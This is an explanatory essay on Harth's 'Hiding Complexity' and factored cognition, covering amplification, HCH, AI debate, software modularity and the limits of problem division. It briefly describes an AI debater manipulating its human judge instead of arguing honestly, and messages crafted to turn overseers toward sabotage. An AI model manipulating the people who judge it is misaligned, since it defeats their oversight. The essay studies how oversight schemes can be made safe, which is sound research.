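# Rafael Harth's "Hiding Complexity" and the division of problems in factored cognition

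## What Christiano and Ought proposed

Factored cognition is a way of solving hard problems by splitting them into many small, mostly independent tasks and giving each task to someone who sees little of the whole. The idea comes from research on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, worked out much of the theory. Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, coined the term and set out to test the idea. In November 2020 Rafael Harth published "Hiding Complexity", a short post on the forum LessWrong. Harth asked what makes a piece of work a subproblem, and what makes one division of a problem better than another. Both questions arise from the earlier proposals, in which whoever divides the problem has a difficult job.

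Those proposals start from the difficulty of supplying a training signal, the measure of performance that an AI system learns from. In the game of Go this is easy, because anybody can see who won, even when the program plays far better than any person. For most work it is harder. Harth (2020), in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, gives the example of a system that makes long-term economic decisions. The results take years to show, so somebody has to judge the decisions in advance, and a person who understands less than the system is badly placed to do it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe the same problem in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*: people can demonstrate a task or grade attempts at it, but neither works once the task is too complicated for them to evaluate.

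Outer alignment is the match between what a training signal rewards and what people want. A system rewarded when people like its answers is not outer-aligned, because people like some false answers. Harth thought it was hard to define a training procedure that avoids this fault and still works for very capable systems, and saw two candidates, iterated amplification and debate. Both rest on the idea, in Harth's words, that "the AI system we train has to help us during training."

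### Iterated amplification and HCH

Harth explains Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, using the example of Hannah, who can answer questions up to some level of difficulty. First, a model called A1 is trained to imitate her answers. A1 is slightly worse than Hannah but far faster, answering in milliseconds questions that take her hours. Hannah then gets access to A1 and can give it any subquestion that doesn't need her full ability. Because A1 answers at once, Hannah should be able to answer harder questions with it than alone. A second model, A2, then learns to imitate the pair. A2 is a little worse than the pair but as fast as A1 and, if all goes well, better than A1. Hannah now consults A2, a third model learns from that pair, and so on, while Hannah's own ability stays the same.

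The imitation step is called distillation, and the consulting step is called amplification. Each distillation loses some competence, and each amplification has to gain more than that or the process stalls. Distillation must also preserve alignment. If Hannah is honest, the model that copies her has to be honest too. If both conditions hold, the argument for safety proceeds by induction. A1 is safe because it copies Hannah, Hannah with A1 is safe because she is using a safe tool, and A2 is safe because it copies the two of them. Harth assumes that distillation has these properties. Christiano and colleagues got the loop to learn complex behaviours, but only in algorithmic environments.

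A2 imitates Hannah with A1, and A1 imitates Hannah, so Hannah with A2 behaves roughly like Hannah consulting many copies of herself, each of whom consults many more. If this continues without end, the result is HCH, short for "Humans consulting HCH". Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016, describes a man named Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Christiano thought this was the best precise account he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he granted that it had plenty of problems. Commenters quickly pointed out that if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the tree grows forever and nobody does any work, so he has to answer what he can and pass on only smaller questions. Christiano agreed that without some such rule, more than one pattern of behaviour fits the definition, and some of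 the patterns may be bad.

Nobody can build HCH, because it needs unlimited copies of one person, and time has to stop for each copy while the copies below her work. It is an ideal for a trained model to approximate. HCH could play perfect chess by having its copies search every line of play. A trained model would have to get the same result with a quick computation, which is impossible for some tasks.

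A node in the tree is one person with one question. Harth specifies a node by the person and her surroundings, the time she has, and the kind and length of message she may send. During that time she can start as many further nodes as she likes, and each answer seems to her to arrive instantly. She must send back her own answer, within the message limit, before her time runs out.

Estimates of how much a finite tree could achieve are guesses. One commenter asked Christiano about a tree with ten levels of people, each with one day and ten questions, for a total of about 1.1 billion working days. Christiano thought such a tree could get roughly as far as general relativity starting without calculus, at least if people could pass along references to material too long to send. He added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent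 in calculus.

HCH comes in a weak and a strong version. In weak HCH, each call creates a new copy, which answers one question and is then discarded, along with anything it learned. In strong HCH, the person who asked keeps a reference to the copy and can ask it follow-up questions or pass the reference on to others. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a mechanism for this, in which each message leaves an agent in a new state with its own label, and a worker can return to any earlier state.

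Around that time, researchers who wrote "HCH" usually meant the strong version. Harth chose the weak one because strong HCH could let Hannah avoid dividing the problem. If the model helping her is already cleverer than she is, she could just keep asking the same copy to continue working on it. That scheme might work, but it wouldn't be factored cognition. Weak HCH prevents this, so the result depends entirely on how well she divides the problem.

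### The hypothesis, and debate

The assumption behind all this, which Harth calls the Factored Cognition Hypothesis, is that every question splits into easier subquestions whose answers settle it, that those split in turn, and that the process ends in questions a smart person can answer in about 15 minutes. The figure matches a thought experiment on Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*. In 15 minutes with a computer, a person can look up facts and do some sums, but can't learn enough of an unfamiliar branch of physics to describe a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry. In the thought experiment, this person can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each with 15 minutes and 100 assistants of its own. Ought wanted to find out which tasks, if any, would still be out of reach.

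Iterated amplification works only if the hypothesis holds at every level of difficulty. Suppose the eighth model, A8, can answer very hard questions, and Hannah wants to use it to answer a question one level harder. She needs subquestions that A8 can answer and whose answers together settle the original. If there are none, Hannah with A8 can't do better than A8 alone, so the ninth model has nothing better to imitate and progress stops. Even if harder questions could be divided, the process would never reach them. Progress can also stop if a good division exists but Hannah fails to find it.

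In debate, AI agents do that search for her. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI agents argue before a human judge. As Harth describes it, the first agent answers a question and gives an argument for the answer. The second picks one step to dispute, and the first has to defend that step with a more detailed argument. The second then disputes a step of the defence, and they continue this way until the disputed step is simple enough for the judge to check. If the first agent changes the subject, it loses. Otherwise, whoever is right about the last step wins the whole debate. Since the judge checks only that step, the verdict's reliability depends on how well the second agent finds and attacks the weakest parts of the argument. Irving relates debate to amplification by saying that a single debate follows one path through the tree of questions,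 the path that most challenges the answer.

Some theory supports debate. Irving and colleagues drew an analogy with complexity theory in which the judge can do only computations of polynomial length, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Alone, such a judge can settle questions in NP, where a short proof of the right answer exists. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nearly everyone believes PSPACE is much larger than NP. The original scheme assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, found rules under which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially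 many. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that a judge needs to inspect only O(log n) steps of the transcript, a number that grows by a roughly constant amount each time the problem doubles in size. These results assume a reliable judge, and whether people are reliable judges is an empirical question, as Irving and colleagues said at the outset.

### Why the pieces are small

Christiano accepts that a person who sees only a fragment of a problem will do some things worse, in exchange for security. In his *Universality and Security Amplification*, an attack is a sequence of messages that makes someone stop cooperating, for instance a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Adding copies of the same person would not help, because the argument would work on all of them. Christiano instead proposes keeping each message too simple to carry an attack. Let kᴬ be the complexity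 of the simplest attack that works on one person, and k⁰ the complexity of the basic questions that nobody can split further. If k⁰ is smaller than kᴬ, the group can break any dangerous question into harmless pieces before anyone has to read it whole.

This requires a measure of complexity, and Christiano tried out one based on probability. Suppose questions are drawn at random by all the methods a well-meaning person might use, and let µ(Q) be the chance of drawing question Q. Its complexity is then k(Q) = −log µ(Q), so rare questions count as complex. Half of the time, the draw takes another question and picks one of its subquestions. "When did this event happen?" could come up while someone is asking whether the event helped to cause the Great Depression, or whether it followed from the Spanish flu. Because it is a subquestion of many larger questions, it is drawn often and counts as simple.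 If each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion has to discard about five bits of information about its parent to be sure of counting as simpler. Loosely, a subquestion is safe if nobody could guess its parent from it. Christiano was certain that this was not the right definition and hoped that someone would improve on it.

He also estimated roughly how many possible questions would be safe. Ten people who each write a test question every 30 seconds, full time, produce about two million a year, and with some skill at picking suspicious ones they could match a much larger random search. Christiano therefore felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions to contain no attack, and quite unsafe with 10³⁰. William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), converts that range into ordinary English and gets messages of 10 to 38 words, or a sentence or two. Saunders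 argues that with so few possible messages, a table of prepared answers could replace the person, so anyone who doubts that a very large number of table lookups could do some task should also doubt that this form of amplification could do it.

Christiano used translation as an example of the drawback. If no translator sees the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds of amplification the group may not know any French and can only recommend a dictionary. He hoped that such a group could still learn to make good use of outside knowledge, including that of human translators.

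Ought had a more practical motive, which was to get the records of human thinking needed to train a model on it. The only concrete method it knew was to have people deliberate through explicit actions in narrow contexts. In short, isolated sessions, workers have little chance to build up an understanding that they don't write down. Ought lets workers pass pointers instead of putting long material in their messages. A pointer is a label that stands for something like a book or a list of a million items, and workers open only the part they need.

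Later in the sequence, Harth stressed that the purpose of dividing problems is outer alignment, not added capability. Someone who cared only about capability could leave Hannah out and build something simpler, closer to AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. The scheme includes Hannah because she can vouch for each small step. Similarly, if debate ended after the first agent's opening statement, it would be an ordinary question-answering system, no less capable than before, but nobody could check its answers. On this view, a divided process would be worth having even if it were no more capable than an undivided one.

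### Ought and Harth

Ought planned to test experimentally how far problems can be divided. In a mid-2018 progress report, it listed a $525,000 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project and two prototype programs, Mosaic and Patchwork, for building trees of questions and answers. By then it had run only informal experiments with single users. It planned to run trials with about five participants next, partly to learn how much harder the work becomes when the workers are truly isolated from one another. It deliberately had hard problems in mind, such as an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook, to be solved by people who have 15 minutes each. An ordinary reader prepares for such an exercise by solving many easier ones and developing a feel for the subject, and it was unclear what could replace that preparation.

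Harth came to the topic from outside. The *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, dated 30 November 2020, contrasts Ought, which had at least five members and had worked for several years, with Harth, "a single person who just finished a master's degree". Ought did mostly empirical work, whereas Harth ran no experiments and relied on mathematics and on introspection about how thinking works. Harth knew of virtually no overlap between their writing.

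In Harth's sequence, the guide to amplification and debate is post −2, "Hiding Complexity" is post −1 and the preface is post 0. The guide is dated 15 November, so "Hiding Complexity" came out in the second half of that month. After the preface come two posts on a mathematical model, one on common misunderstandings, one on human intuition and a last one on whether the schemes can scale. Harth published posts −2 and −1 as prologues that could stand alone, and most of "Hiding Complexity" is about how anyone thinks through a hard problem, with or without a machine to consult.

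## Harth's claim that a subproblem is work with a short result

"Hiding Complexity" starts by asking how solving a subproblem differs from just thinking about a problem. Someone with a hard problem can think about it for an hour and make progress, or can solve a well-defined subproblem whose solution helps with the whole. Harth expects most people to feel that these are different activities, but the difference is hard to state. Making progress means learning something new, and whatever a person learns could count as the solution to some problem, so an hour of unstructured thought technically solves subproblems too.

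Harth proposes that the difference lies in the length of the solution. He defines a solution as "the information about the subproblem relevant for solving the entire problem", which leaves out everything else the solver learned. In his example, a chess player spends an hour looking for her best next move. She may end up with ideas about many moves and a clearer view of the position, which she probably can't write down briefly. Suppose instead that she asks how good it would be to move her bishop to e5, and finds that her opponent could then mate her in four turns (Harth writes "check"). The solution is three words long, "Be5 is terrible." She may have gone through hundreds of positions, but she can forget them all and still choose her move.

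Results can be more or less short, so there is no sharp line on this account between a subproblem and a stretch of thinking. The length of the result also depends on the larger problem. A player who only wants to cross a move off her list needs a result of just three words. If the same attack also threatens her after other moves, she needs to know how it works, so the same question needs a longer result.

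### Software, learning and a model without memory

Harth uses software to explain why length matters. A larger project has more code, and each piece is also harder to write, because it depends on more of the other pieces and more can go wrong. In Harth's example, a company plans a system of 900,000 lines. An amateur can write a 50-line Python procedure without bugs in an hour. At that rate the system would take 18,000 hours, or six weeks for a hundred amateurs working 30 hours a week. Harth guesses that this estimate is too low by a factor of at least 20.

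Now suppose the system divides into three parts of 300,000 lines each, with few connections between them. A team building one part doesn't need to know how the other two work. It needs only their interfaces, which are short specifications of how they relate to its own part. Harth draws each interface as smaller than a single component of the system. The team's job is only slightly harder than a free-standing project of 300,000 lines, and the whole system should take little more work than three such projects. For this team, each of the other two parts is a subproblem, and its interface is the solution.

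Harth therefore measures the quality of a decomposition by the total complexity it hides. In a bad decomposition, each team has to keep track of much of what the others are doing. Harth thinks the same holds for one person working alone, because people can think about only a few things at once and long solutions are hard to apply to the rest of the problem. Harth admits in a footnote that the software example is idealised. Real decompositions are rarely so clean, finding one is part of the work, and each part has to be divided further, which may go less well.

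Harth then applies the idea to learning. People cope with a complicated world by describing it at many levels, each of which hides more than 99% of the detail. In a plan for the day, a trip to the grocery shop is just an amount of time and a result. Preparing a presentation takes many precise actions, but someone who knows how to break the job up may find every step easy. A new concept seems to have many parts until the learner finds a representation that hides them, and a field of mathematics feels simple to a person who has mastered it. Harth advises readers to keep studying a subject until it feels easy, because people forget what they barely understood. Harth also mentions, without endorsing it, the extreme view that learning is almost entirely a matter of hiding complexity.

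Harth's evidence for these claims is introspection and everyday experience. One commenter asked whether they imply that a brilliant, forgetful professor has an ordinary memory and a lot of practice using it well, which an experiment could test. Harth answered that the post claims only that everyone's capacity is small, and that differences between people might still come from memory. But conversations with professors had led Harth to think that better internal representations were the more likely cause.

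Harth turns to factored cognition only at the end of "Hiding Complexity". In amplification, a person consults a model that has no memory and can give only short answers, so she can't just tell it to keep making progress. She has to choose subproblems whose solutions fit into a short message. Harth thinks a good learner looks for the same kind of subproblem, so factored cognition "primarily asks you to do something that you want to do anyway". A commenter asked whether factored cognition could then answer exactly those questions whose subject a person can learn. Harth said no, because dividing a problem adds overhead, sometimes a great deal, that a single learner doesn't have.

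### Information hiding

The idea was almost fifty years old in software. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small program. The program reads lines of text, makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. Most programmers would write one module to read the text, one to make the shifts, one to sort them and one to print them. These modules all use the same tables in memory, so whoever writes one has to know how the tables are laid out.

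In Parnas's alternative, each module hides a design decision. One module stores the lines, and the others access the text only through calls, such as one for the third character of the second word in line 40. If the programmers later pack the characters differently, they change only that module, whereas under the division by steps they would have to change every module. The interfaces in the division by steps are complex table formats, which the groups must design together before anyone can work alone. In Parnas's version, they are mostly function names and parameter types. The finished program could be identical in both cases, since only the division of the work and the knowledge each programmer needs have changed.

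Parnas found a fault in this design too, which shows that even a short interface can reveal too much. The interface of the module that makes the shifts hid the module's method but specified the order in which the shifts would be delivered. No other module needed that order to be specified, and specifying it ruled out a version that produces the shifts in alphabetical order from the start.

This is close to Harth's principle, but Parnas's criterion is whether a module hides a decision that may change, regardless of how long its output is. A text with ten words to the line has ten shifts for every line, so the shifting module represents a text ten times as long as the original. The other modules can use it because they retrieve one character at a time. Programmers work from a short description of the module, however long the data behind it is. In Harth's chess example, by contrast, the answer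 itself is short. Harth granted part of this in a reply to a commenter, saying that knowing exactly what a software component takes in and gives out doesn't solve that part of the problem, because somebody still has to write the code.

### What a cost model shows

Harth's factor of 20 can be compared with COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. Its basic version estimates effort from size alone:

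effort in person-months = a × (thousands of lines)^b

The lecture slides *Constructive Cost Model*, adapted from Allan Caine, give a = 2.4 and b = 1.05 for small, stable projects with little innovation, and a = 3.6 and b = 1.20 for complex, tightly constrained ones. They classify projects above 300,000 lines as complex, so the higher constants suit Harth's system better. The table uses both pairs and converts the amateur's 18,000 hours to months at 152 hours per month.

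| Effort in person-months | a = 2.4, b = 1.05 | a = 3.6, b = 1.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 lines at the amateur's rate | 118 | 118 |
| 900,000 lines as one project | 3,000 | 12,600 |
| Three separate projects of 300,000 lines | 2,900 | 10,100 |

The amateur's estimate is too low by a factor of about 26 or 107, which supports Harth's "at least 20". The explanation is less well supported, because even a perfect division into three unconnected projects saves only about 5% or 20%. The saving would be well over half if each part also moved down into the middle class, which covers average projects of up to 300,000 lines, but dividing a complex and tightly constrained system into three doesn't make its parts average.

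Most of the gap is unrelated to program size. In the formula, a is the effort needed for a thousand lines. With the lower constants, that is 2.4 person-months, or about 365 hours, for work that the amateur supposedly does in 20. The estimate is already wrong by a factor of 18 at a thousand lines, and growth to 900,000 lines multiplies the effort per line by only 1.4. With the higher constants, the two factors are 27 and 3.9. Slides by Potok, of the University of Tennessee, give a range of 20 to 1,250 lines per person-month for professional work, whereas the amateur's rate comes to 7,600. Professionals do much more than write code. In one 1956 breakdown of very large programs, coding took a tenth of the effort, and specification and testing took the rest.

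However, COCOMO probably underestimates how much division saves, because Boehm fitted it to real projects, whose teams already divided their programs into modules. According to Parnas, even the notorious problem systems of 1972 were highly modularised. The table therefore compares one divided project with three divided projects, and nobody has figures for a 900,000-line program written as a single piece. A better test of Harth's idea would keep program size fixed and vary the quality of the interfaces.

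Boehm and Royce come nearer to that in *Ada COCOMO and the Ada Process Model*. They attribute the rising effort per line to the confusion that arises when many people work in parallel on intertwined, half-defined tasks. If N people have to coordinate on an issue, there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. They recommend keeping the design team small until it has written interfaces that a compiler can check, and only then bringing in the larger team. A project that does this, removes its main risks early, keeps its requirements stable and has staff who know the method gets an exponent of 1.04 instead of 1.20. For a program of 100,000 lines, the estimate falls from 703 person-months to 336.

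Early interfaces are only one of those four conditions, and each can change the exponent by at most 0.05. On a program of that size, the interfaces alone could save about a fifth. These figures rest on little data, because the method had by then been used on only one small project and part of a large one. COCOMO came within 20% of the true cost about 70% of the time on Boehm's own projects, and did considerably worse on some others. These limited figures support Harth's view that good interfaces make large projects cheaper, but suggest a smaller effect than the post implies.

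### A long answer that is easy to use

The objection that troubled Harth most was an example from abstract computing. The problem is to find XOR(f(a), f(b)), where f is a function with a long output and XOR compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. A commenter pointed out that the natural division is to have one worker compute f(a), have another compute f(b), and then combine the results. Both results are long, yet these look like good subproblems because the results are so simple to combine.

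Harth called this a really good comment and conceded that "it's possible that the post is not quite right", which mattered because the rest of the sequence relied on it. But he replied that the answer to the whole problem grows as fast as the answers to the parts, and that a different division has shorter answers. One worker can find the XOR of the left halves of f(a) and f(b), and the other the XOR of the right halves. If f returns 1,000 bits, the workers return a total of 2,000 bits under the natural division and 1,000 under Harth's, which only need joining end to end. Harth thought his subproblems might be no harder than the natural ones, depending on f, and preferred them if the workers could solve them.

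The new division adds no computation if each half of f's output can be computed separately. But for many functions, producing any part of the output takes nearly all of the computation. Each worker then has to compute both f(a) and f(b), which makes four computations instead of two, and each needs both inputs. The idea becomes absurd when taken further, since a thousand workers could return one bit each, the shortest answer possible, and compute f up to 2,000 times in total.

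The commenter's own measure, which is something like the total effort of solving the problem with a given division, avoids this. Long answers add to the effort, as do questions that take a long time to write and work that several people repeat. The commenter would even count an hour of unstructured thinking as a subproblem, though an inefficient one, provided that the thinker writes down everything learned and hands it on. This view is closer to Harth's than it sounds, since his measure is also a matter of degree and he already counts the search for a decomposition as effort in the footnote on software. But the two measures can rank the same pair of divisions in opposite orders, as they do here when f takes a lot of work to compute, and total effort then gives the more sensible ranking.

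Another commenter's example also involves repeated work. A pizza chain wants an app for iPhones and an app for Android phones. If the Android team ignores everything the iPhone team does, its job gets harder, because it can't copy the design. Harth replied that the software analogy doesn't have to fit in every respect, and that it fits on the key point of how the rest of a project makes one team's job more complex. That is true, but the example raises another problem. The iPhone design is useful to the Android team, so in Harth's sense it is part of the solution and makes the solution longer. A short interface that leaves the design out hides complexity, but the company then has to do the design work twice.

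### Length and context

In a later post of the sequence, Harth pointed out another weakness of length as a measure. Any statement may need an unlimited amount of context, so its word count doesn't show how complex it is. For example, "Now, we have y = a·b" means nothing to a reader who hasn't seen where y, a and b come from. Harth still thought a statement's complexity could stay low if whoever builds the argument chooses the steps well, so that a judge needs only a small part of the argument to check one step.

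"Be5 is terrible" also needs context. A player looking at the board already has it. In weak HCH, the person asking has to describe the position before a fresh copy can assess the move. The answer is still three words long, but the question is much longer, and measuring only the answer leaves out that difference.

The length of the results therefore accounts for part of the effort of dividing a problem. In the setting of Harth's post, results also have to be short, because the model can send only short answers and a solution that doesn't fit is useless however easy it was to find. Ought's pointers loosen this requirement. A worker can pass on a long string by its label without reading it, much as Parnas's modules use stored text without knowing how it is stored. Someone who held pointers to f(a) and f(b) could ask for their XOR without looking at the 2,000 bits. Only what a person must read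 and keep in mind to use the result has to stay short.

More generally, the commenter with the pizza chain suspected that useful ways of dividing problems are common but depend entirely on the problem. Harth had at first set out to write about this, but found the results unimpressive and dropped them. Harth came to think, without strong evidence, that factored cognition was less tied to particular subjects than it had seemed. Parnas's example gives both views some support. The advice to hide decisions that may change applies to any program, but to follow it, Parnas had to know which decisions about an index were likely to change. He listed five, including the input format and whether all the lines would fit in memory. Harth's measure, like the commenter's total cost, can rank two decompositions once somebody has found them, but finding them takes knowledge of the problem.

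## Whether someone who does not yet understand a problem can divide it

Harth later added a correction to his summary of "Hiding Complexity" at the end of the sequence. He wrote that the post assumes "a bird's eye view of the problem", so it applies mainly to an honest agent in debate and less to a person who starts out not understanding the problem. In amplification, that person is Hannah. Knowing that the best division has the shortest results doesn't help her if she can't see the possible divisions.

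### Finding an explanation and checking one

Harth's mathematical model shows the gap between the two positions. In it, a cognition space consists of all the statements a particular person could consider, each with a number that measures how hard it is for that person to verify. Verifying a statement is different from understanding it. For example, most people understand the claim that, given any finite set of prime numbers, one can construct a prime outside it, but many couldn't verify it. An explanation of a statement is a list of other statements, plus the claim that together they imply it. An opponent can dispute that claim like any other.

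Harth compares the honest debater to a professor, who knows the answer and picks the statements that demonstrate it most clearly. A person in HCH is more like a student trying to find the answer. Both will probably divide the problem of computing 987 × 123 in the same way. But if the question is whether there are infinitely many primes, the professor goes straight to the claim about constructing a new prime, which few people would think to ask about unless they knew the proof.

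One of Harth's exercises treats this as a search problem. Suppose the right answer has n possible explanations, one easy and the rest hopelessly hard, and a node has time to examine 100 at random. If n is 10,000, it finds the easy one 1% of the time. An ideal debater, which by definition can search every explanation, picks the easy one at once.

However, a node can use the whole tree below her. If she could number the 10,000 explanations and give 100 to each of 100 copies of herself, one copy would find the easy one. Harth accepts that HCH can make many fruitless attempts. But real explanations don't come in a numbered list, and each part of an explanation has many possible explanations of its own, so the number of combinations soon becomes enormous. When judging what HCH could do, Harth also rules out a brute-force search through all the possibilities.

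For debate, Harth could prove a theorem about which questions the ideal version can handle. It builds a set of statements in stages, starting with those the judge can verify directly. The next stage adds every statement that has an explanation consisting only of those, the one after adds every statement that has an explanation within the enlarged set, and so on without end. Ideal debate can handle a question exactly when its correct answer enters the set at some stage. The agent defending the answer chooses explanations so that the hardest statement the judge might face is as easy as possible, and the attacking agent steers toward that statement. The proof goes stage by stage, showing that if the defender can bring every part of an explanation down to something the judge can verify, it can do the same for the statement being explained.

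The theorem shows that an honest defender can win, but not whether a liar can too. Harth argues that a liar would find it hard. If every explanation of a false statement contains at least one false part, a perfect attacker can point to a falsehood at each step, and the debate ends on one. The liar then needs that final statement to look simple and obviously true, because the defender wins only if the judge is very confident. Even so, Harth thought that running this bare version would be "a recipe for disaster". A superintelligent defender might manipulate the judge instead of arguing, and an attacker who can only point at statements could not warn her.

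Harth found no such theorem for HCH. In HCH, a person divides every question, so a full model of it would need a model of how that person thinks. HCH can also fail on a question that has an easy explanation if nobody in the tree finds it. Harth therefore gave up the idea of a single Factored Cognition Hypothesis that would hold or fail for both HCH and ideal debate. He describes ideal debate as HCH plus a hypothetical "decomposition oracle" that gives each person in the tree the best way to divide their question. In practice, a trained agent replaces the oracle and divides questions imperfectly.

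### Few rounds of asking and solving

The last post of the sequence is about what HCH loses by having no oracle. Harth compares a person at the top of an HCH tree, who has one hour, with a person who thinks about the same problem alone for a hundred years. Both divide problems. Someone multiplying 12 by 17 in her head, for example, soon finds herself working out 10 × 17, an easier problem her mind has produced from the original. Both people in Harth's comparison also ask one question at a time and can use each answer to choose the next question. In this sense, people keep revising a decomposition as they work rather than drawing it up all at once.

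The lone thinker can go back and forth between asking and solving millions of times, whereas the node has to stop after an hour. Harth calls this the alternating problem. The node's one advantage is that she gets a full answer to each question at once, provided it isn't too hard for the tree below her. Whether that makes up for so few rounds depends on how much each answer helps her.

If every answer covered a fixed fraction of the way to the solution, a node would need about the same number of questions for any problem, however hard. Harth thinks three examples make this absurd:

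- Someone who wants to write 1/(a + bi) in the form c + di, and asks how to make the denominator real, is almost finished.
- Someone who has to prove that a certain operator isn't nilpotent (that no power of it is zero), and asks what "nilpotent" means, has taken a small step.
- Someone who wants to know whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and asks for the smallest proven gap between primes, has got almost nowhere.

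In a footnote, Harth calls the last of these the twin prime conjecture, but it is Goldbach's conjecture. It still appears to be open. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), a preprint from December, treats it as unproved and cites a check of the even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸.

Harth's alternative is that an answer adds a fraction c of the progress already made, because people who understand a problem better ask better questions. A chess player who has studied several lines may notice that her opponent's bishop can trap her queen in most of them, and then ask how to deal with the bishop. She couldn't have asked that at the start. If progress begins at 1, then after t questions it is

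f(t) = (1 + c)^t

With c = 0.1, 50 questions multiply a node's progress by about 117. A lone thinker who gains a thousandth as much from each question needs about 47,700 questions to make the same progress. At five seconds a question, that takes 66 hours, a very small part of a hundred years.

HCH therefore has a ceiling. A node who gets perfect answers from her copies can give a perfect answer herself only up to some level of difficulty. Above that level, building up an understanding of the problem takes more rounds than she has.

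The formula gives an answer the same value whether the copies spent an hour on it or a billion hours, which understates the node's progress. Correcting this changes little, because even if every answer doubled the node's progress, the lone thinker would catch up after about 347,000 questions, or 20 days. The assumption that the lone thinker's progress keeps compounding is more doubtful. After a million questions, her progress would have grown by a factor of more than 10⁴³, and nobody knows whether human understanding can grow like that. Harth offers the formula only as an approximation and says that progress on real problems comes in irregular jumps.

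### What fits into a message

Harth calls the other handicap the translation problem. A node has to put her thoughts into text for her copies, and gets only text back. If the tree below her works for 1,000 hours, she receives its message without having done the thinking. That makes some skills impossible to acquire, because people learn them from a very large number of examples. A strong chess player can judge certain positions at a glance, but can't write that ability down for someone else to learn in an hour.

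Text also loses context. A copy may discover something that matters more to the whole problem than her question does, and leave it out because nobody asked for it. Harth thinks the concept of ideal debate began as a footnote, though it became central to his sequence. This is a difficulty for the argument of "Hiding Complexity", in which a solution contains only the information relevant to the whole problem. A copy who sees only a fragment is badly placed to know what is relevant.

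Steven Byrnes, commenting on the post, raised a similar objection based on how he thinks the brain works. He thinks of understanding as many small routines that stay inactive until they recognise a situation they apply to. A programmer can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because other knowledge comes to mind when a file path or a call to a system library makes the rule false. Byrnes compares this to someone who sits silently in a team meeting until a colleague suggests an idea that she tried last week without success. In factored cognition, she would present a report and leave before the idea came up. This made him "cautiously pessimistic", though he agreed that the approach was worth trying. Harth replied that he had reached similar conclusions, but that a problem isn't necessarily unsolvable.

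The two handicaps are connected. If a node could pass on complete notes, then after 50 questions she could give them to a fresh copy to continue, and that copy could do the same. The chain would then have no limit on its rounds. Even poor notes would be enough in Harth's growth model, because each node multiplies progress by 117, so the chain moves forward as long as each handover preserves more than 1/117 of it, which is less than 1%. Real copies would do worse, since they would spend part of their hour reading and would still lack any skill that doesn't fit into notes. But the alternating problem would shrink a great deal, so much of the case against HCH depends on the limit on message length.

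Christiano wanted short messages for security, and Harth wanted a limit on their length to stop Hannah from simply telling a copy of herself to continue. If each node could pass its full notes to the next, the chain would be close to one person thinking for a very long time, and its success would be little evidence about whether people can divide problems into independent pieces.

### Getting help with the division

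A node who doesn't know how to divide her question could ask her copies how to do it. Harth doubts that this would help much, because if good questions come from the answers to earlier ones, finding the perfect questions in advance should be about as hard as solving the problem. In his own work, two early drafts, "Target systems" and "Dependency Graphs", each answered a subproblem he had set himself, and he learned only by writing them that the subproblems were bad.

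Asking for advice again later makes more sense, but then the node has to explain everything she has worked out so far, and she is again limited by what she can convey in text. Harth speculates that finding the division may be most of the work. He says that when he is stuck, he wants another angle on the problem, which solving one more subproblem wouldn't give him.

Strong HCH also lets a node go back to an earlier copy. In Byrnes's comparison, this would let the team call their colleague back into the room. Somebody would still have to realise that she was worth calling, whereas in the real meeting she speaks up without being asked. Harth later regretted not paying more attention to strong HCH, but thought it would solve only the problem of missing context.

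Harth tentatively concluded that an HCH tree would not be superintelligent. He also predicted, with 85% confidence, that Ought's experiments would not demonstrate "something roughly equivalent to solving the hardest exercise in a textbook" with a structure like strong HCH, if each person was unfamiliar with the material and had at most 30 minutes. Before writing the sequence, he would have given the same prediction 50 to 60%.

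Rohin Shah, who summarised the sequence for the Alignment Newsletter, agreed with most of it but saw no reason to rule out brute force. Amplification is meant to approximate a tree of perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) people. If each person consults two others, the tree reaches that size at a depth of 99, so 99 rounds of training would be enough if distillation were perfect. Shah guessed that imperfect distillation might require a hundred times as much training, which still seemed reasonable to him. He didn't expect reasoning by that many people, or even by a billion, to look like one person's thinking.

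Harth's search exercise gives an idea of how far brute force could go. If 10³⁰ nodes each examine 100 possibilities, they cover 10³² in total, which is enough to try every combination of eight successive choices with 10,000 options each, but not nine. They could search much longer sequences if they could recognise a good choice before reaching the end, because they could then settle each choice before moving to the next. Brute force therefore helps most when people can tell they are getting closer to a solution, which someone who doesn't understand the problem often can't do.

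Harth asked Shah whether amplification could work even if no experiment with people ever solved a hard textbook exercise. Shah thought it could. He didn't expect a small number of people to solve one without extra tricks, and didn't think Ought did either. From early on, Ought had discussed ways to get larger trees, such as automating the division of problems or storing strategies for reuse, possibly with machine learning. Shah added that Ought tended to choose experiments whose success would support a case for safety, and failure in such an experiment doesn't show that factored cognition can't work. On this view, Harth could be wrong about HCH even if he is right about the exercise.

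Learned or stored decompositions address Hannah's difficulty more directly than a larger tree does, because she no longer has to work out how to divide the problem. They also bring amplification closer to debate, because a trained model would do part of what the oracle does. Hannah would then need some way to tell whether the model's suggestions were good.

### Where debate has to search

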